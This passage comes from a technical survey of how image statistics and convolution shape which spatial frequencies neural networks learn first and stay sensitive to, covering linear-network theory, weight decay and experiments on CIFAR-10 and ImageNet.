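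For the second measure, they blended one test image into another in small steps, typically 50 to 100. They recorded the class probabilities at each step, took the Fourier transform, and calculated the share of amplitude above a fixed frequency. During training, this share rose when the two images came from different classes and fell when they came from the same class. More accurate CIFAR-10 models had higher function frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class, so their predictions changed sharply between classes but little within each class. The pattern held whether the improvement came from longer training, a better architecture, more data or better data augmentation.

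On ImageNet, the gap in function frequency between paths within a class and paths between classes also widened during training. Within a class, however, the frequency fell for ResNets and rose for CoAtNets, which combine convolution with the attention layers of transformers. ResNet-50 also had higher function frequencies in classes with more varied images. The steady rise from low to high frequency that the theory describes therefore fits the regions between classes much better than the regions within them.

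Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also ran something close to the checkerboard comparison. They kept the function frequency of the label wave fixed and varied its direction, using a Fourier basis image (a pure wave pattern) of a different image frequency each time. A CIFAR-10 network fitted the label wave most readily along low, but not zero, image frequencies. Function frequency cannot account for that difference, because it was the same throughout. They suggested that low-frequency variation is common in photographs and so gives the network densely packed examples, that the high frequencies are weak, or that convolution is responsible, but they did not determine which. The weakness of the high frequencies may explain much of the difference, since photographs differ so little along a fine-grained pattern that the label wave would barely rise or fall across the collection.

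### What convolution adds

Most of the evidence suggests that convolution biases networks towards high image frequencies, not low ones. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) starts from earlier theory about linear CNNs, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. In these networks, when the filters are as wide as the image, gradient descent favours solutions that use few frequencies, without preferring low or high ones. Practical CNNs use small filters, often 3×3 pixels, and a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies.

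A smoothing filter with the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ cannot isolate the slowest pattern in a row of 32 pixels. It multiplies a wave of $v$ cycles by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi v/32)$, so it passes 99% of a one-cycle wave, 85% of a four-cycle wave and half of an eight-cycle wave. On a 32×32 image, 827 of the 1,024 frequency coefficients lie above 8 cycles, and a filter that has to spread its response will tend to put much of it there. In Ortega Caro and colleagues' experiments, the shift towards high frequencies grew with depth, even though stacking layers widens the area that the filters cover together, which should make this argument weaker for deep networks.

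They tested the idea by hiding a faint random pattern in CIFAR-10 images, with a different pattern for each class. Each pattern was confined to a narrow band at 10–20%, 40–50% or 80–90% of the maximum frequency, and was weaker in the higher bands, where photographs have less power. The table gives the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Similar linear networks score roughly 35% to 41% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

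| Network | Low-band signal | Middle-band signal | High-band signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Full-width filters | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Small filters, shared weights (ordinary convolution) | 100% | 94% | 98% |

Every network learned the low-band signal, so that column does not distinguish them. Only ordinary convolution made good use of the other two signals. Small filters alone were not enough, since the network with small filters but separate weights at each position gained little.

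The same preference appeared in adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image designed to make a classifier err. Those that fooled CNNs contained more high-frequency energy than those that fooled vision transformers of similar accuracy. On MNIST, whose digits contain little useful fine detail, the difference between architectures disappeared, so the effect depends on the images as well as on convolution. These experiments measured trained networks, so they do not show which band a CNN learns first. They fit the late high-frequency peak that Lin and colleagues found in the input gradient much better than the early low-frequency one.

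*On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels* (Geifman, Galun and colleagues, 2022) develops the kernel theory for very wide CNNs. Like fully connected networks, these learn low function frequencies first, but the bias is weaker for functions that depend on only a few pixels. In one numerical example, which used a related kernel for networks that train only their last layer, the eigenvalues fell with frequency $k$ as about $k^{-5.6}$ when the function varied with one pixel and as $k^{-11.5}$ when it varied with four. For a fully connected network, the exponent was close to −12 in every case. The theory also predicts that CNNs favour functions of neighbouring pixels over functions of distant ones. Filter size affects the strength of this preference but not the exponent.

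Geifman and colleagues stress that their frequencies describe the learned function, not the power spectrum of individual images. Their results still bear on the checkerboard, because their kernel for a CNN that ends in a fully connected layer treats all pixels alike. All weighted sums of pixels therefore share one eigenvalue, and the checkerboard score and the average brightness are tied again. If anything, the preference for neighbouring pixels helps fine texture, because a network can detect it within a small patch, whereas detecting a gradual change in shading requires comparing distant parts of the picture.

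Both lines of work make assumptions about the inputs, and the kernel changes when the inputs do. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) shows that in very deep networks in a nearly linear regime, the kernel's eigenvectors align with the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns along which its examples vary most. Such a network learns low frequencies first when the largest variations in its training data are low-frequency, as they are in photographs.

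## How image statistics could set the order of learning

The statistics of photographs, unlike function frequency, give a reason to expect a network to learn average brightness before a checkerboard score. Gradient descent corrects a weight faster when its input varies more, and photographs vary far more in brightness than in checkerboard strength. For a classifier that is just a weighted sum of pixels, an exact formula gives the size of this effect.

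### Gradient descent on a weighted sum of pixels

Take a collection of images $x$ with the average image subtracted, and give each a label $y$, say $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs. The classifier's score is $w\cdot x$, with one weight per pixel, and linear regression looks for the weights that minimise the average of $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-y)^2$. If the steps are small, gradient descent moves the weights according to

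$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \langle y\,x\rangle - \Sigma w, \qquad \Sigma = \langle x x^{\mathsf T}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets are averages over the training images and $t$ is the number of steps times the step size. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how strongly each pixel varies together with every other. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the data, also known as principal components. Each one is a pattern of light and dark, and the strengths of different patterns are uncorrelated across the images.

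Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the strength of pattern $k$, and $c_k$ the covariance of that strength with the label. The equation then splits into a separate one for each pattern. Starting from zero weights,

$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = c_k - \lambda_k w_k, \qquad w_k(t) = \frac{c_k}{\lambda_k}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\right).$$

The weight converges to $c_k/\lambda_k$ during training. The bracket is the share of this final weight reached by time $t$. At a given time, this share depends only on the variance, and the time needed to reach any given share is inversely proportional to the variance.

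The labels still matter, because they fix $c_k$. If a pattern has no correlation with the label, its weight settles quickly at zero and the classifier gains nothing. Pattern $k$ lowers the loss by

$$\frac{c_k^2}{2\lambda_k}\left(1-e^{-2\lambda_k t}\right),$$

so two patterns that correlate equally well with the label end up removing the same amount of error, but the one with more variance does so sooner. The images set the pace, and the labels determine whether there is anything to learn.

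### From principal directions to spatial frequencies

Principal directions become waves if image statistics are the same everywhere in the picture. The covariance between two pixels then depends only on the displacement between them. In a row of $n$ pixels whose ends join up, write $C(r)$ for the covariance at displacement $r$. Applying the covariance matrix to a wave with $v$ cycles gives

$$\sum_{m'} C(m-m')\,e^{2\pi i v m'/n} = \Big[\sum_{r} C(r)\,e^{-2\pi i v r/n}\Big]\,e^{2\pi i v m/n},$$

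which is the same wave multiplied by a number. Every wave is therefore a principal direction, and the number in brackets is its variance, the value of the power spectrum at that frequency. The same calculation works in two dimensions.

If power falls as 1/f², we can calculate how long each wave takes to learn. The last column of the table shows what share of its final weight each wave has reached when the one-cycle wave is at 90%.

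| Cycles per image | Variance (f = 1 is 1) | Learning time (f = 1 is 1) | Share of final weight reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 44% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 13% |
| 8 | 1/64 | 64 | 3.5% |
| 16 | 1/256 | 256 | 0.9% |

A wave with 8 cycles takes 64 times as long to learn as a wave with one, and the checkerboard on a 32×32 image takes 512 times as long. Each doubling of frequency holds roughly equal power, but this does not speed up learning of the high frequencies, because every wave has its own weight and is learned at its own rate. The gap depends strongly on the exponent, so with the 1/f³ power that Randono measured on STL-10, the 64-fold gap between 1 and 8 cycles becomes 512-fold, and with 1/f it would be eightfold.

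The argument uses the following assumptions:

- The score is a weighted sum of pixels, with no hidden layers and no nonlinear functions.
- Training uses squared error and plain gradient descent, with small steps and weights that start near zero.
- Pixels vary together in the same way everywhere in the picture, including across opposite edges.
- Power falls steeply with frequency.
- Low frequencies carry some information about the label.

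Photographs satisfy the third assumption only roughly, because skies tend to be at the top and objects near the middle. Wang and Pehlevan note that in a collection of aligned faces, the leading principal directions are coarse variations in face shape, which are low-frequency but not pure waves.

Common training practices weaken the second assumption. Wang and Pehlevan show that, in linear denoisers, adding noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs raises the rate at which each direction is learned from $\lambda_k$ to $\lambda_k+\sigma^2$. The same holds for regression on labels. Noise with the same variance as the 8-cycle wave would cut the gap in learning speed between 1 and 8 cycles from 64-fold to about 33-fold. Preconditioned gradient descent, which Jiang and colleagues studied, can remove the gap almost entirely.

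### Depth does not disturb the order

Real networks have several layers, whose weights multiply one another. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that in a wide linear network depth changes the speed of learning but not its order. For a network with $L$ layers, step size $\eta$ and suitably scaled random starting weights, the combined weight along direction $k$ after $t$ steps is approximately

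$$w_k(t) \approx q_k^{\,t}\, w_k(0) + \left(1-q_k^{\,t}\right) w_k^{\mathrm{opt}}, \qquad q_k = 1-\eta L \lambda_k ,$$

where $w_k^{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the best possible weight and $\lambda_k$ is again the variance, up to a constant factor. Five layers make every direction learn five times as fast and leave the ratios between directions unchanged. The reason is that, in a wide network, the product of the other layers acts almost like multiplication by one, so each layer contributes the same update as a single-layer model. This approximation eventually breaks down, but Hacohen and Weinshall proved a looser version for later in training, in which the variance still governs the speed. They call the effect principal-component bias, and they stress that it is blind to the labels.

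In both a five-layer linear network and a linear convolutional network, each trained ten times, the weights for high-variance directions in the images reached their best values first. Whitening the images, which rescales them so that every direction has the same variance, removed this order.

Nonlinear CNNs showed the effect mainly at the start of training. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 small CNNs on five classes of small mammals and tested them on images reduced to their leading principal components. Accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell when the images kept 1 or 10 components, but it kept rising when they kept 100 or 1,000. The networks therefore relied on the highest-variance components early and used lower-variance ones later. The order in which CNNs learned individual images also correlated strongly (0.85) with the order in linear networks. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, however,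 whitening only modestly reduced the agreement between separately trained networks about which images to learn first. Agreement fell by about half for the fastest-learned fifth of the images, so variance seems to matter most in the first stage of learning.

Hacohen and Weinshall kept the images of a two-class dataset but changed the labels so that the first 10, 50 or 500 principal components were enough to separate the classes. Nonlinear CNNs learned the labels faster when fewer components were needed, and it made little difference whether the new labels resembled the true ones. This fits the regression formula, in which the labels determine which directions a classifier needs and the variance along each direction determines how long it takes to learn.

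Chowers and Weiss (2023), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found further evidence that labels matter little at the input end of a network. They measured how the first layer's bank of filters distributes energy. The distribution differed greatly from that of the random starting weights, yet was nearly the same across starting points, datasets and architectures, even when the labels were random. A formula they derived for linear CNNs also closely fits the first layers of ResNet and VGG. According to the formula, the layer approaches a whitening transformation as training continues, which for photographs means boosting fine detail relative to shading.

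### The modes of the image-label correlation

Hacohen and Weinshall's result concerns wide networks with ordinary starting weights. A network that starts with tiny weights behaves differently, because the growth of each layer is limited by the others. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023) analysed this case for a two-layer convolutional network in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*. The first layer slides a single filter, or kernel, over the $n\times n$ image, wrapping around at the edges. The filter is as large as the image. The second layer is fully connected and turns the result into one score per class. The network has no nonlinear functions and is trained on squared error with small steps.

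The labels come into their theory through the image-label correlation matrix,

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \langle y\,x^{\mathsf T}\rangle ,$$

where $y$ is now a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each row of the matrix is the average image of one class, scaled by that class's share of the data. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of modes,

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha\, \phi_\alpha^{\mathsf T}.$$

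Each mode pairs an image pattern $\phi_\alpha$ with a list $u_\alpha$ of how strongly each class displays it, and the singular value $s_\alpha$ measures the mode's strength.

Suppose two equally common classes have average images $m_1$ and $m_2$ with the same overall contrast. One mode has the pattern $m_1+m_2$, the content the classes share, and the other has $m_1-m_2$, the content that separates them. Each mode's singular value is proportional to the size of its pattern. If the classes look alike on average, the shared mode is strong and the separating mode is weak. With more classes, the strong modes usually correspond to broad distinctions, such as animals against vehicles, and the weak modes to finer ones.

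To solve the equations, Pinson and colleagues assumed that the patterns $\phi_\alpha$ are also principal directions of the images. The assumption is exact when all images in a class are identical, and becomes less accurate the more they vary.

### An S-shaped curve for each mode

The simplest case is a dataset in which each class consists of a single wave, with a different frequency for each class. Let $a_\alpha$ be the strength of mode $\alpha$ in the network's own predictions, which starts near zero and should end at $s_\alpha$. It is proportional to the product of a Fourier coefficient of the kernel and a matching weight in the fully connected layer. The gradient for each of these two factors is proportional to the other factor and to the remaining error, $s_\alpha-a_\alpha$. If the two start out equal, they stay equal, so the mode grows in proportion to its current size:

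$$\frac{da_\alpha}{dt} = 2 n d_\alpha \eta\, a_\alpha\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha), \qquad a_\alpha(t) = \frac{s_\alpha\, e^{2nd_\alpha\eta s_\alpha t}}{e^{2nd_\alpha\eta s_\alpha t}-1+s_\alpha/a_\alpha(0)} .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, which Pinson and colleagues write as $\lambda$, and $t$ counts training images. The factor $d_\alpha$ is 1 for a uniform image and $1/\sqrt2$ for any other wave, because a wave splits its strength between two opposite Fourier coefficients.

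The curve is S-shaped. For a long time almost nothing happens, then the mode rises steeply and levels off at $s_\alpha$. It reaches half its final strength after

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{1}{2nd_\alpha\eta s_\alpha}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s_\alpha}{a_\alpha(0)}-1\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, learning time is proportional to $1/(n\,d_\alpha\,s_\alpha\,\eta)$. A sentence in the paper puts $n$ and $d_\alpha$ in the numerator, which contradicts this curve and the derivation in the supplement. A two-layer fully connected network follows the same curve without the factors $n$ and $d_\alpha$. Convolution speeds up every mode by a factor of $n$ because the kernel acts at every position, but $d_\alpha$ slightly slows every mode except the uniform one.

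The two-layer network also narrows the gap in learning time between frequencies. For a class whose image is a single wave of amplitude $b$, the variance is proportional to $b^2$ but the singular value only to $b$. If amplitude falls as 1/f, the 8-cycle class takes roughly 8 times as long to learn as the one-cycle class, compared with 64 times in a single-layer regression.

Other work on linear networks shows that this staged learning depends on the training procedure. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that a six-layer network trained on random batches still learned its modes in order of strength, but more slowly than with full gradients. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, describes starting weights for which the modes do not emerge one after another. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026)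 compares gradient descent, which learns the strongest modes first from tiny starting weights, with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser. Spectral gradient descent orthogonalises each update, making all its singular values equal, so a strong mode no longer grows faster merely because its gradient is larger.

### Competition between frequencies

A realistic mode contains many frequencies. Pinson and colleagues showed that the kernel does not pick them all up. If no two modes share a frequency, the squared size of the kernel's Fourier coefficient $k_j$ at frequency $j$ obeys

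$$\frac{d|k_j|^2}{dt} = 2n\eta\,|\phi_{\alpha,j}|\,|k_j|^2\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha),$$

where $|\phi_{\alpha,j}|$ is the amplitude of frequency $j$ in the mode's pattern. The mode's strength $a_\alpha$ is a weighted sum of the $|k_j|^2$ for all its frequencies. Each coefficient grows exponentially at first, at a rate set by its amplitude in the pattern. All of them depend on the same remaining error, and once the fastest growers have used it up, growth stops for the rest.

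Because the remaining error is common to all the frequencies in a mode, their relative growth is easy to calculate. By the time the strongest frequency's squared coefficient has grown a millionfold, the squared coefficient of a frequency with half its amplitude in the pattern has grown by the square root of that, a thousandfold. If the two started equal, the weaker one ends up a thousand times smaller and contributes almost nothing to the prediction. A frequency with 90% of the strongest one's amplitude ends up about a quarter of its size, so several frequencies with similar amplitudes can all contribute. The differences are smaller when the weights start larger, since they then need less growth to fit the labels.

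Pinson and colleagues call the result dominant frequency bias. A fully connected network can store the whole pattern of a mode in its first layer, whereas a CNN's kernel ends up as a sum of a few waves. Earlier theory had shown that linear CNNs with image-sized filters favour solutions with few frequencies, and competition between frequencies determines which ones. When several modes share a frequency, a coefficient that grew for an early mode starts from a much higher value when the next mode is learned, so frequencies that dominate the first modes tend to remain in the final kernel.

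### From pure waves to photographs

Pinson and colleagues tested the theory on four kinds of data. In one test, the images were 16×16 and each of the four classes was a single cosine wave, with amplitudes of 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The predicted curves matched the measured ones for both the convolutional and the fully connected network. According to the formula, the last three classes should take about 3, 6 and 15 times as long to learn as the first, if the logarithm is ignored.

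The second dataset contained one 64×64 image each of a circle, an octagon, a square and a star. Its strongest mode was roughly the average of the shapes. The CNN learned the four modes one by one, after about 2,000, 9,000, 16,000 and 55,000 training samples. At each point, the kernel was a sparse mixture of the dominant frequencies of the modes learned so far.

Photographs in a class vary too much to fit the assumption that they are nearly identical. Pinson and colleagues used the first four classes of CIFAR-10 (airplanes, automobiles, birds and cats) and subtracted the overall average, which left three modes. One shows a central object on a blue background and mainly identifies airplanes. Another shows a vague, reddish front view of a car. The last shows an object on a largely green background and identifies birds. The network again learned the modes in rapid, successive steps, and the kernel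 again kept only a few frequencies. The fully connected network had learned all three modes after about 18,000 samples, with a training and test loss of about 0.21, and then began to overfit. The CNN needed many more samples but did not overfit, possibly because its kernel used so few frequencies. Neither loss reached zero, since a linear classifier cannot separate all these photographs.

The final test used two deep CNNs on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Both had four convolutional layers with 8×8 filters, and one was made nonlinear with ReLU activations and max-pooling. The researchers could track the mode strengths $a_\alpha$ in both, because these can be computed from any network's predictions. The modes rose in stages and levelled off at the same values in both networks, though later in the nonlinear one. The nonlinear network still reached a lower loss, so it must have learned something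 that class averages do not contain. The test did not track the frequencies within the filters, so it gives little evidence about whether dominant frequency bias survives in deep networks.

Small filters also complicate the link between image statistics and the order of learning. Wang and Pehlevan proved the inverse-variance law for linear diffusion models, where it applies frequency by frequency when the filters are as large as the image. A narrow filter instead learns the statistics of small patches, and in their simulations with faces, smaller filters weakened the order and sometimes reversed it. In a nonlinear network without convolution, trained to generate faces, a hundredfold drop in variance made learning take only about five to nine times as long, whereas the linear theory predicts a hundred times as long. The near-simultaneous learning they found in convolutional networks depended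 on width, and networks with 4 channels per layer kept more of the order than those with 128. All these networks output images, so the results do not carry over directly to classifiers.

### What class averages leave out

In the regression argument, waves are the principal directions because image statistics are the same at every position in an image. But if shifting a photograph changed neither its label nor its chance of being in the collection, the average image of every class would be a uniform colour, and a linear classifier could use only frequency zero. In practice, class averages have some structure, such as the blue surround of an airplane, because photographers frame their subjects in habitual ways. The other differences between classes lie in correlations between pixels, which a linear classifier cannot use.

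Ricci and colleagues studied networks that can use those correlations. They trained a two-layer nonlinear network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first the network did about as well on the swapped patches as on the originals, so it was relying on amplitudes alone. Later it got worse on the swapped patches, which showed that it had begun to use phases.

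The shape of the power spectrum affected this second stage even when it carried no information about the class. Ricci and colleagues analysed a single artificial neuron separating two classes that had the same average and power spectrum and differed only in the phase of one wave. They proved that if the spectrum is flat, the neuron needs more than roughly $N^3$ training examples, where $N$ is the number of the neuron's inputs. They conjecture that if the spectrum is steep and the wave that differs is among the strongest, the number of examples grows only slightly faster than $N$. This conjecture rests on a partial derivation supported by simulations. In a simulation, the neuron first aligned with all the strongest waves and then dropped those that did not help. They found a similar speed-up in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs with a common amplitude spectrum rather than a flat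 one. A steep spectrum can therefore steer a nonlinear network towards strong frequencies before it has learned which ones are useful.

### Dominant frequencies and low frequencies

In all these results, networks learn strong frequencies first, and nothing in the mathematics requires those frequencies to be low. Pinson and colleagues say that the bias they found is towards the dominant frequencies of each mode, whether high or low. In their pure-cosine test, the network learned the wave with 4 cycles last, after waves with about 5 and 7 cycles, because it was the weakest of the four.

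For photographs, the two descriptions mostly coincide. Power falls steeply as frequency rises, and averaging over a class weakens the high frequencies further, because fine details appear in different places in different pictures and cancel out, while a blue or green background remains. Pinson and colleagues also observe that broad distinctions between shapes correspond to low frequencies, so a network that learns the broad distinctions first will learn low frequencies first, though they leave the exact relation to spectral bias for future work. On this account, low frequencies are learned first because of the statistics of photographs. If the classes differed most strongly in a fine pattern that always appeared in the same place, a linear CNN would learn that pattern first.

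## How image statistics shape what the trained network responds to

Given enough time, gradient descent on a linear regression brings each pattern's weight to the pattern's covariance with the label divided by its variance. Among patterns that correlate equally well with the label, the one with the lowest variance therefore gets the largest weight, and a network that only had to fit its labels would finish training most sensitive to faint, fine detail. This can change because gradient descent ends at particular weights even when many settings fit the training data, and because weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, shrinks every weight. Both effects depend on how large the weights must be to produce a given response, and in a CNN that size is determined separately for each image frequency.

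### One chain of multiplications per frequency

The rule that a convolution acts on each frequency separately, known as the convolution theorem, carries over to a stack of layers. Take a linear CNN with $L$ layers whose filters are as wide as the image and wrap around at the edges. The first $L-1$ layers are convolutions and the last is a weighted sum. The whole network then computes a single weighted sum of the pixels, and its coefficient at frequency $f$ is

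$$\hat v(f) = \hat w_1(f)\,\hat w_2(f)\cdots \hat w_L(f),$$

where $\hat w_l(f)$ is the Fourier coefficient of layer $l$'s weights. If one layer blocks a frequency, no later layer can restore it. The size of $\hat v(f)$ is also the network's frequency sensitivity, because it gives the change in the score per unit of change in the image at $f$.

A fully connected linear network also computes a weighted sum of pixels, and both designs can produce any such sum. Any difference between them must therefore come from training. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, worked out that difference for two classes that a weighted sum can separate perfectly. With the loss they used, the weights keep growing for as long as training continues, so they asked which direction the weights settle into. For a fully connected network of any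 depth, it is the direction of the separating classifier with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the CNN, it is a solution of

$$\min_v \sum_f |\hat v(f)|^{2/L} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\, v\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every training image } n,$$

where $y_n$ is $+1$ or $-1$. With more than two layers the problem has no tractable exact solution, and the theorem only guarantees a stationary point, where no small change reduces the sum to first order.

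The exponent arises because each coefficient is a product of $L$ factors. The lowest total of squared weights that produces a coefficient of size $|\hat v|$ is $L|\hat v|^{2/L}$, reached when every factor has size $|\hat v|^{1/L}$. Suppose a classifier could use either one frequency with a coefficient of 1 or four frequencies with coefficients of ½, which have the same sum of squares. In a one-layer network, both options need the same total of squared weights. The four-frequency option needs twice as much with two layers, 2.8 times as much with four, and nearly four times as much with very many. Deeper linear CNNs are therefore more strongly biased towards solutions that are sparse in frequency.

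Ortega Caro and colleagues found signs of this sparsity in trained networks. In another version of their hidden-pattern experiment, the class signal occupied a random 20% or 10% of the frequencies of CIFAR-10 images. When the share fell from 20% to 10%, the score of a linear network with full-width filters rose from 70% to 80%, while that of a fully connected linear network fell from 53% to 45%. Both score about 41% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Nonlinear versions of the two networks showed the same contrast, although the theorem does not cover them.

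The penalty treats all frequencies alike, so it gives no reason to favour low ones. That preference has to come from the images.

### Shrinkage by weight decay

Godfrey and colleagues brought the images in through weight decay. Let $\lambda$ be its strength, so that training minimises the loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of all squared weights. They proved that for an $L$-layer linear CNN with full-width filters, this is equivalent to minimising the loss plus

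$$\lambda L \sum_f |\hat v(f)|^{2/L}.$$

This form holds for grey images and a single output. With colour images and several classes, $\hat v(f)$ is a small matrix and the exponent applies to each of its singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues had covered only one output.

With one layer, the penalty is the sum of squared coefficients, and the problem is ridge regression, a standard method with an exact solution. Let $\tau(f)$ be the variance of the training images at frequency $f$. Godfrey and colleagues assumed that different frequencies are uncorrelated across images, which they found to be a reasonable approximation for CIFAR-10. The solution is then

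$$\hat v(f) = \frac{\tau(f)}{\lambda+\tau(f)}\;\hat v_{\text{LS}}(f),$$

where $\hat v_{\text{LS}}$ is the least-squares coefficient that training would reach without weight decay. Where the images vary a lot, the penalty hardly matters. Where they vary little, a large weight buys only a small reduction in the loss, and the penalty removes most of it.

With two layers, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in the lasso. Each coefficient shrinks by $\lambda/\tau(f)$, or to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The table is calculated for power that falls as $1/f^2$, so $\tau=\gamma/f^2$ with $\gamma$ constant, and for an unpenalised coefficient of 1 at every frequency.

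| Cycles per image | One layer, λ/γ = 0.01 | One layer, λ/γ = 0.1 | Two layers, λ/γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

Increasing weight decay tenfold raises the ratio between the first and last rows from about 10 to about 83. The effect of depth depends on the size of the coefficient. At 10 cycles, a coefficient that would be 10 without the penalty would shrink to 5 in the one-layer network but only to 9 in the two-layer one. Godfrey and colleagues conjecture that small coefficients are typical because modern networks start with small weights.

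They conclude that sensitivity falls steadily as frequency rises. This holds if the unpenalised coefficients are roughly equal, as in the table, but they need not be. Suppose instead that every frequency correlates equally well with the label. The unpenalised coefficient is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, and the final one to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\tau(f)}}{\lambda+\tau(f)},$$

which is largest where $\tau=\lambda$. With $\lambda/\gamma=0.01$, the peak is at 10 cycles, where the sensitivity is five times that at one cycle. At 30 cycles it is still three times as high. With $\lambda/\gamma=0.1$ the peak moves down to about 3 cycles. The formula therefore predicts that weight decay pushes sensitivity towards the strong frequencies, but the finished network may still be most sensitive to the middle of the range.

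### Tests on natural and high-pass images

Godfrey and colleagues expected from the theory that a CNN's sensitivity would follow the variance of its training images across frequencies, and that the match would improve with depth and weight decay. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, on ImageNette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), and on high-pass versions of both, made by removing every coefficient with at most 8 cycles in both directions. This filter removes about a quarter of the coefficients of a CIFAR-10 image but well under 1% of those of a 224×224 ImageNette image, so they also tried one that removed a quarter of the ImageNette coefficients.

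To measure sensitivity, the researchers computed how strongly the network's outputs respond to a small change in each Fourier coefficient of a validation image, then averaged over images and over all coefficients at the same distance from frequency zero. They rescaled each curve to the same total so that only its shape mattered. They repeated every training run from five random starting points.

The clearest support for the theory came from CNNs with full-width filters and ReLU activations, which differ from the networks it describes mainly in being nonlinear. As Godfrey and colleagues added layers to these CNNs, the networks' sensitivity on CIFAR-10 matched the image statistics more closely, for both natural and high-pass images. Stronger weight decay had the same effect in a four-layer network of this kind and in a small practical CNN with small filters and max-pooling.

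VGG networks, a family of plain deep CNNs with 3×3 filters, matched the statistics of their training data less closely. When trained on natural CIFAR-10 images, they were generally less sensitive to higher frequencies. Training on high-pass filtered images produced a U-shaped sensitivity curve with its minimum near the filter's cut-off. Depth had no clear effect on natural images, since the deepest VGGs were less sensitive to both low and high frequencies. On ImageNette, depth and weight decay mattered less than on CIFAR-10, and high-pass training changed the curves much more when the filter removed a quarter of the coefficients.

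Krishnamachari and colleagues independently measured sensitivity and found that a ResNet-50 was most sensitive to high frequencies after training on CIFAR-10, to low frequencies after training on photographs of house numbers, and to middle frequencies after training on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result seems to contradict Godfrey and colleagues, but the two groups summarise the gradient differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues add up the squared response over all coefficients at the same distance from zero frequency, and there are more coefficients at greater distances. A network equally sensitive to every coefficient would therefore give a rising curve in their study and a flat one in Godfrey and colleagues' study. The contrast between datasets is better evidence that training data affect sensitivity, because the architecture and the measure stayed the same. However, it cannot separate the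 effect of the power spectrum from the effect of which frequencies distinguish the classes.

### Where the predictions fail

High-pass training images contain nothing at the lowest frequencies, so $\tau$ is zero there and the formula predicts zero sensitivity. Godfrey and colleagues found that networks trained on these images were still sensitive to those frequencies. They were generally less sensitive than networks trained on natural images, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

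The low-frequency sensitivity that remains after high-pass training may be left over from the starting weights. Gradient descent does not change weights along directions in which the images don't vary. In the linear CNNs, this sensitivity did seem to shrink only slowly, if at all, during training, as this explanation predicts. But many of the nonlinear networks were more sensitive to low frequencies after high-pass training than before it, which leftover starting weights can't explain. Godfrey and colleagues therefore suspect nonlinear functions, small filters and pooling. A 3×3 filter, for example, has only nine weights, too few to cancel the more than 250 low frequencies at once.

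ResNets did not follow the predictions about depth and weight decay. The curves for natural and high-pass CIFAR-10 images still differed, broadly as expected, but there was no visible trend with depth, and stronger weight decay made the networks relatively more sensitive to high frequencies. Godfrey and colleagues did not find the reason, but a likely one is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In a linear network, it turns the factor $\hat w(f)$ into $1+\hat w(f)$, so when weight decay shrinks $\hat w(f)$ to zero, the frequency passes through unchanged instead of disappearing. Residual connections also violate a condition of Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, which requires that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

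Contrastive learning reversed the pattern. This method trains a network without labels to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. Godfrey and colleagues used it to train AlexNets, an older type of CNN, on synthetic images whose power, like that of photographs, was concentrated at low frequencies. The trained networks were more sensitive to higher frequencies. The training objective rewards outputs that spread evenly in all directions, and the researchers suggested that a network can only achieve this by amplifying the weaker, high frequencies.

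Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, analyzed a simple CNN with one convolutional layer, a squaring nonlinearity and an average over all positions. They assumed that image statistics are the same at every position, and they used a loss that matches the usual contrastive loss when the outputs are Gaussian. They proved that the best network measures a limited set of frequencies and is sensitive to each in inverse proportion to its average power, which they call partial whitening. If the altered versions of the image also contain noise, very weak frequencies become unreliable, and the best network uses a middle range of frequencies that forms a ring in the frequency plane for most image collections.

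When Torralba and Weiss trained such networks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and several kinds of synthetic images, most of the filters became waves, as predicted. Stronger image alterations, close to current practice, produced localised filters instead. Image statistics therefore shape the trained network under both kinds of training, but training on labels with weight decay suppresses the weak frequencies, while contrastive training amplifies them.

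### Small filters

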